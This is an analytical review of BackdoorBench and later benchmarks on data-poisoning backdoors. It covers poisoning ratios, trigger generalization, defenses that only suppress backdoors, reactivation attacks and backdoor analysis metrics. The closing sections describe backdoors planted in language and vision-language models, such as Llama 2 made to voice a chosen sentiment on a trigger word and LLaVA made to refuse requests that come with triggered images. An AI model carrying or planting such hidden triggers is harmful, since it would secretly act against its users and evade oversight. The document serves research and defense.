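Under the six defenses in the table's first row, a higher poisoning ratio mostly helps the attacker. Five of them filter suspicious samples. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned images leaves 500 at a 10% ratio but only 5 at 0.1%. The sixth, CLP, prunes neurons. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more neurons in the backdoor, so CLP can't prune enough of them without hurting clean accuracy.

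The preprint concludes that a higher poisoning ratio doesn't guarantee a better attack and may make the attack easier to defend against. That is true for some defenses, but an attacker who doesn't know which defense to expect can't infer a safe ratio from it. The preprint also gives opposite explanations for ANP and CLP, two defenses that prune neurons. More poison supposedly makes the neurons easier to find for one and harder to remove for the other. Both explanations could be right, because the two methods choose neurons by different criteria, but the group didn't test either explanation by intervening on the neurons.

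The choice of images to poison matters more at low poisoning ratios. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on how confidently a clean model classifies each image. Random selection and one of the rules generally beat the other two at a 1% ratio, but the differences mostly disappeared at 10%. The choice can also matter a good deal for clean-label attacks. *A Set of Generalized Components* reports an ASR of 17.06% when a clean-label version of BadNets poisoned half of the target class in Tiny ImageNet, or 0.25% of the training set. Selecting the images by their loss raised the ASR to 32.22%. Tests that pick images at random may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker can do with few samples.

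### Sensitivity to settings

The main grid fixes each method's settings, so the preprint varies them in separate experiments on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. For attacks, the settings that matter most are those that control trigger strength, such as the patch size in BadNets, the mixing strength in Blended, or the number of colours BppAttack leaves in the image. In SIG and Input-Aware, two settings add to each other's effect. In WaNet and TrojanNN, one setting must reach a certain level before the other has any effect.

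In the 2022 tests, a larger BadNets square made the attack more effective but easier for defenses to find. A higher frequency in the SIG trigger made that attack both stronger and harder to remove.

The group varied one setting of each defense against BadNets and Blended at a 5% poisoning ratio. For the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP, this strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. These methods require the defender to choose how many neurons to delete, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the damage to clean accuracy. NAD requires a similar choice about how much weight to put on imitating its teacher model. Too much weight badly reduces clean accuracy, while too little leaves the Blended backdoor in place.

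ABL and I-BAU showed little sensitivity, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how both methods unlearn samples they have identified or reconstructed. ABL may not be this stable at every setting, since raising its flooding value, a floor that keeps the training loss from falling too low, often weakened the defense in the 2022 supplement. Those tests also covered a second dataset and a second network, and sensitivity differed widely between them. A pruning defense that ranks low in the grid may need only a different threshold, but nobody can tell in advance which one a given model needs.

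### Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

All these results rely on ASR, which measures whether the original trigger still works on the defended model. A defense could lower ASR by suppressing the backdoor without erasing it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used BackdoorBench to test whether defenses erase the backdoor or only suppress it. They applied five defenses that clean up a trained model to models attacked with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC, then briefly retrained the defended models on a small set of images that included a few poisoned ones.

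The backdoor came back after retraining for all five defenses. Average ASR recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method, though both had been among the best defenses before retraining. The pattern held across datasets, networks and poisoning ratios.

Two controls make this convincing. The same retraining didn't create a backdoor in models that had never contained one, so the few poisoned images weren't enough to plant it. It also didn't restore the backdoor in models that had undergone "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes the model on images containing the real trigger, labeled correctly. Real defenders don't know the trigger, but the result shows that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor more thoroughly than the usual defenses do.

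Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which an attacker may not have, so Min and colleagues also looked for small changes to triggered images that would revive the backdoor without changing the model. These raised ASR by 66.13 percentage points on average. Changes developed against one defense still gave an average ASR of 32.1% against the others. They had little effect on clean models, which Min and colleagues take as evidence that they revive a remnant of the backdoor and don't merely fool the network. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an earlier version of the method fooled clean models too, and the final version explicitly penalises changes that work on an exactly purified stand-in for a clean model. The retraining test doesn't have this problem, so its result is stronger.

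To explain the difference between defenses, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the defended model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

At t = 1 this is the defended model, and as t falls it moves back towards the backdoored one. With the ordinary defenses, ASR had risen above 20% by the time t dropped below one half. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up over 80% of the weights. Ordinary defenses apparently stop as soon as ASR is low, at a point where a little retraining can restore the backdoor.

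Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), pushes the model further along the path away from the backdoored model. At each step, it computes the update from a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is more active. It uses reconstructed triggers in place of the real one. The table shows average ASR at a 5% poisoning ratio.

| Dataset and network | Before defense | After PAM | After PAM and retraining | After exact purification and retraining |
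|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.09% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 96.32% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.30% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.63% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

PAM's success supports the explanation, since moving the model further from its starting point made the backdoor harder to revive. On Tiny ImageNet, however, clean accuracy fell from 73.10% to 68.23%, and SSBA still returned to an ASR of 14.26%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different step sizes for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. They report that the step size matters little above a certain value and suggest using clean accuracy to guide the choice.

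Wu reached a similar conclusion with Zhu and Liang in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (May 2024), which argues that the original backdoor still exists in defended models. It considers attackers with full access to the defended model, those who can only query it, and those who must develop their attack on substitute models. The paper appeared two months before the expanded preprint, but none of the preprint's five metrics would detect a dormant backdoor. A model can have a DER near 1 and still regain most of its backdoor after brief retraining.

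Min and colleagues tested only defenses that repair a finished model. Methods such as DBD and AC train a new network on the suspect data after filtering it or withholding its labels, so when they work, the final network may never have learned the backdoor. Those are also the methods that tend to fail as the poisoning ratio rises. Plain fine-tuning wasn't among the five defenses either, so its sudden success against heavily poisoned models may also come from suppressing the backdoor.

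## How backdoors are learned and where they show, 2024 to 2026

Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's analysis tools to study how networks learn backdoors and which parts of a network carry them, mostly on CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18. The attack success rate measures whether a backdoor works but doesn't answer either question. The researchers usually measured a pattern and proposed an explanation, but rarely tested the explanation with a further experiment.

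### Which images the attacker poisons

Attackers usually choose the images to poison at random, and their success can vary a lot when they repeat an attack. The three rules that Wu and colleagues compared with random selection all favour images that a clean model finds hard:

- Least confidence picks the images with the lowest confidence in the true class.
- Maximum entropy picks those whose confidence is spread most evenly over the classes.
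- Minimum margin picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes.

In tests with BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, minimum margin was the rule that performed as well as random selection at a 1% poisoning ratio, where the choice matters most.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they call the search for a rule that reliably beats random selection an open problem. The two weaker rules may collect odd or mislabelled images, which a network can memorise individually without learning the trigger. Many of the images in a poisoned set of 500 would then do little to teach the trigger, but this would matter less in a set of 5,000. A researcher could check this by removing the trigger from the poisoned training images and counting how many the model still assigns to the target class.

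### Triggers that differ from the one in training

The group had already found in 2022 that a model trained on a faint Blended trigger also responds to stronger versions. The later experiment uses three attacks with five triggers each and tests every trained model on all five. For BadNets, the square is in one of the four corners or in the middle. For Blended, the mixing strength ranges from 0.01 to 0.4, and for SIG, the wave's strength ranges from 5 to 40.

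Models responded to a wider range of triggers when the poisoning ratio was higher. With Blended and SIG, triggers stronger than the one used in training usually worked once their strength passed a threshold, while weaker ones often failed. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, a square in the top left corner could activate a backdoor trained with a square in the top right, and vice versa, but squares in the bottom corners could not activate either backdoor. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

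Wu and colleagues then compared how strongly the triggers activated the neurons in each layer. Activation fell as the square moved away from its training position, and rose as the Blended trigger was mixed in more strongly. When the picture was strongly blended during training, the response to a faint one faded quickly from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that activation is a good sign of whether a trigger will generalize. But this is a correlation, and distance from the training position can't explain the BadNets result, because the top left corner of a square image is as far from the bottom left as from the top right.

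A simpler explanation may be that the training code flips images horizontally at random, as many training programs do. This moves a square from the top left to the top right but never to the bottom. The CIFAR-100 result would fit if training on that dataset left out the flips. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment without flips would show whether this explanation is right.

### Backdoor activation ratio

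Wu and colleagues ran five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny to study how architecture affects a backdoor. Blended worked about equally well on all three, and BadNets worked especially well on VGG19-BN. The three attacks with image-specific triggers (SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack) were generally weaker on VGG19-BN.

The group introduced the backdoor activation ratio (BAR) to explain these differences. It gives each layer a score in four steps:

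1. Take a trained model and a set of images, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. Record every neuron's activation for every image.
3. For each neuron, find the k images that activate it most and calculate the share of them that carry the trigger.
4. Take the highest share among the layer's neurons as the layer's BAR.

If nine of the ten images that most activate a neuron contain the trigger, the neuron scores 0.9. If no other neuron in the layer scores higher, the layer also scores 0.9.

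At a 1% poisoning ratio, the area under the curve of BAR scores across the layers closely matched the ASR. For each attack, networks with larger areas had higher success rates. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that BAR is a good tool for studying backdoors, but some of the agreement follows from BAR's definition. If a backdoor works, the output neuron for "airplane" must be highly active on triggered images, and the neurons just before it probably are too. The earlier layers are more informative because a high score there doesn't follow from a high ASR.

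BAR also rewards luck, because it keeps only the best neuron in each layer. The following chance check is a separate calculation, not one from the preprint. Suppose k is 10 and a layer has 512 independent neurons that don't respond to the trigger at all. Each neuron has a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, that all ten of its top images carry the trigger. The chance that at least one neuron reaches a perfect score is

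1 − (1 − 1/1,024)⁵¹² ≈ 0.39.

So the layer would have a BAR of 1 about 39% of the time, and at least 0.9 more than 99% of the time. Real neurons are not independent, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky score. A larger k also makes high scores by luck less likely. With k = 100, the best of 512 such neurons would typically score about 0.65. Wider layers still have more chances for a lucky score, so comparing BAR between layers or networks of different widths is risky. Researchers could measure the effect of luck by shuffling the "clean" and "poisoned" marks and recalculating BAR. They should also test a clean model, because a neuron that detects bright corners would respond to the BadNets square even without a backdoor.

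The BAR curves of VGG19-BN varied widely between attacks and datasets, and were sometimes low even near the output. The other two networks had steadier curves. Both have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections amplify the backdoor's activation, but they call the analysis preliminary.

The evidence for this suggestion is weak. ConvNeXt-tiny also differs from VGG19-BN in its filters, normalization and activation function. VGG19-BN learned less overall on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where its clean accuracy was 44.94%, against 57.81% for PreAct-ResNet18 and 66.11% for ConvNeXt-tiny. BadNets also does well on VGG19-BN, the only one of these networks without residual connections, which would be unexpected if those connections amplified backdoors in general. A direct test would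 remove the connections from PreAct-ResNet18, or add them to VGG19-BN, and change nothing else.

### Sharp and flat points of the loss

Wu and colleagues compared models with a 10% poisoning ratio by computing the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian separately on clean and poisoned images. On clean images, most models were at fairly flat points of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. On poisoned images, the eigenvalues depended mostly on whether the trigger was the same for every image.

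| Trigger | Attacks | Loss on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all images | LF, SIG, TrojanNN | Flatter than on clean images |
| Shared by all images | BadNets | Very sharp |
| Specific to each image | Input-Aware, SSBA, WaNet | Can be very sharp |

Wu and colleagues say the flatness partly explains why shared triggers generalize well. BadNets is the exception. They propose that its white square strongly activates one path through the network, which gives some layers large Lipschitz constants and makes the loss sharp. They don't report testing this, although the benchmark has a tool for calculating Lipschitz constants.

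The model's confidence may explain part of the contrast. For two classes, the curvature of the usual training loss with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.24 when p is 60% but about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the loss tends to be flat for images that the model classifies with near certainty. A shared trigger that covers the whole image may lead to more certain predictions than a small square or a trigger that changes from image to image. Comparing attacks at equal confidence would separate the two explanations.

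WaNet was also unusual on clean images, where its largest eigenvalue was 176.2. Wu and colleagues infer that a backdoor can affect how a model learns ordinary images. But a WaNet attacker controls the training process, and their published WaNet model files include an additional kind of image used in training. The sharpness could come from that procedure rather than the backdoor. Training a model on the same additional images without the poisoned ones would show which is responsible.

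The group repeated the measurement after using ABL, ANP, NC and NAD against BadNets and Blended. The loss generally became sharper on clean and poisoned images, especially after ABL and ANP. But it stayed flat on clean images after NC and NAD, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that defenses based on fine-tuning change the model more gently.

The results on poisoned images mean little here, as they themselves point out, because a defended model no longer sits at a minimum for those images. If d is a small change to the weights w, the loss is approximately

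L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. At a minimum g is zero, so H alone determines how quickly the loss rises. After a successful defense, the gradient on poisoned images is no longer close to zero, and some small changes lower the loss by bringing the backdoor back.

### Why networks usually learn poisoned images faster

The 2022 supplement reported that networks learn the backdoor early in training. Wu and colleagues later tracked the training loss for BadNets, Blended and SIG, and found that more poisoned data or a stronger trigger generally made the loss on poisoned images fall even faster. They interpret this to mean that a network learns the simple link between the trigger and the target class before it learns the complex links between objects and their classes.

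One of three measures used to examine more closely how models learn the Blended attack was the forgetting ratio, which counts how often a model assigns a training image its given label in one epoch but not in the next. For poisoned images, it fell when either the mixing strength or the poisoning ratio rose.

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) measures how far different images push a weight in the same direction. For one weight, it is

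GSNR = (mean gradient)² / variance of the gradient,

where the mean and variance run over a group of images. Suppose four poisoned images give a weight the gradients 3, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4 and the variance is 0.5, so the GSNR is 16 / 0.5 = 32. If four clean images give 4, −3, 2 and −1, the mean is 0.5, the variance is 7.25 and the GSNR is only about 0.03. Individual clean images can push the weight nearly as hard, but they largely cancel out.

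The third measure, the gradient norm, is the overall size of the gradient. The gradient norm and the GSNR were both higher for poisoned images at every ratio and strength tested, but this doesn't guarantee fast learning when poisoned images are rare. At a 0.1% ratio, about 88% of random batches of 128 images would contain no poisoned image, so the poisoned images together push the model only weakly towards the backdoor.

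Wu and colleagues attribute the high GSNR to the poisoned images sharing one target class, while clean images belong to many. They attribute the large gradients to the variety of the poisoned images, which come from different classes but must all be classified as the same one. Both explanations are plausible, but the preprint doesn't test either.

The second explanation doesn't fit every attack. SIG poisons only images of the target class, so its poisoned images lack that variety, but the network still learns them quickly. A fairer test of the first explanation would compare poisoned images with a single clean class, because ordinary airplane images also share one label. This would show how much the trigger adds. Another test would use a version of BadNets that gives each class a different wrong label. If the GSNR fell, the shared target would be an important cause.

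BadNets is an exception to fast learning. In some of its experiments, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly than on clean ones, even though the finished model had a high ASR. Wu and colleagues believe that the square is too small to survive augmentation, the random changes made to training images to help the model generalize. A rough calculation supports them. A common form of augmentation adds a four-pixel border to a 32 × 32 image and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. A three-by-three square in the corner would then stay whole only 31% of the time and disappear completely 40% of the time. A frog labelled "airplane" that has lost its square is simply a mislabelled image, which a network learns slowly. Test images keep the whole square, so the ASR can still be high. Wave patterns and blended pictures cover the whole image, so they survive the cropping. Training BadNets without augmentation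 would test this explanation.

The exception matters for defenses such as ABL that rely on the model learning poisoned images quickly. If it learns them slowly, ABL may isolate clean images instead, as it did against LC at a 5% ratio. An attacker who knows about the defense could also choose a trigger that augmentation often damages, as long as the model still learns it eventually.

### Language, speech and image generation

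In July 2024, Wu and colleagues planned to extend BackdoorBench to language, speech and robotics, and to generative models such as large language models and diffusion models, which create images from random noise. In November 2025, their repository still listed only image datasets and no release after version 2.0.

Other benchmarks now cover much of what was planned for BackdoorBench. They include *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The newest is *BackdoorVLM* (2025), for models that answer questions about images. Li Liu, the corresponding author of *BackdoorDM*, also co-authored the expanded BackdoorBench.

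| Benchmark | Makers | Coverage | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorMBTI | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, University of Macau | Classifiers for images, text and audio | 17 | 7 |
| BackdoorDM | Led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) | Diffusion models, with and without text prompts | 9 | 4 |
| BackdoorLLM | Singapore Management University, University of Melbourne, Fudan University | Large language models | 8 | 7 |
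| BackdoorVLM | Fudan University, Singapore Management University, University of Melbourne | Vision-language models | 12 | – |

None of the four repeats the BackdoorBench experiments, but some of their results bear on the same questions. *BackdoorVLM* supports the idea that small patches are harder to learn. In one test, the attacker wanted the model LLaVA-1.5 to refuse any request that came with a triggered image. At a 1% poisoning ratio, a small patch of random noise had an ASR of 0%, while Blended reached 97.3%. At 5%, the patch reached 99.0%. Longer training also raised the patch's ASR at the 1% ratio, as one would expect if the model learns it slowly. But SIG, which covers the entire image, also had an ASR of 0% at the 1% ratio, so trigger size doesn't fully explain the results.

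The same benchmark offers some support for the claim that networks learn the easiest link first. When attackers trained LLaVA-1.5 with a word and a patch together, the word alone later triggered every refusal and the patch alone triggered none. The model apparently did not learn the patch because the word already predicted the answer.

Yu and colleagues found that ABL cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 94.86% to 0% at a 10% poisoning ratio, so the slow learning of BadNets doesn't always defeat ABL. But clean accuracy also fell, from 77.10% to 54.11%. On speech commands, an audio version of Blended still had an ASR of 93.52% after ABL. ABL also failed against BadNets on text, where it left the model with 48.96% accuracy on a two-class task, about as good as guessing. The settings may have caused that failure, rather than slow learning of the poisoned sentences. Yu and colleagues don't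 report learning speeds, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

BAR assumes that at least one neuron in a layer responds strongly to the trigger. In a diffusion model that works without text prompts, Lin and colleagues found a few neurons that responded much more strongly to poisoned input at the start of image generation, but the difference then faded. The trigger in that attack is part of the initial noise, so it may be most visible at the start. In a text-to-image model, the differences were more even across neurons and became clearer later. A score that keeps only the best neuron could miss a backdoor spread over many neurons, although these examples come from one attack on each kind of model.

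Li and colleagues found that the choice of trigger also matters in language models, but that its effect depends on the task. When they tried to make Llama 2 13B express a chosen sentiment about a topic, a single trigger word had an ASR of 74.49%, while a number such as "2024" had an ASR of only 13.17%. They suggest that numbers are not distinctive enough for a large model to link with the attacker's answer. Yet the same model can learn the number as a trigger, since its ASR was 93.33% when the attacker wanted a fixed refusal. The difficulty must therefore depend partly on the behaviour the attacker wants, which BackdoorBench can't vary in the same way because its models only choose a class.
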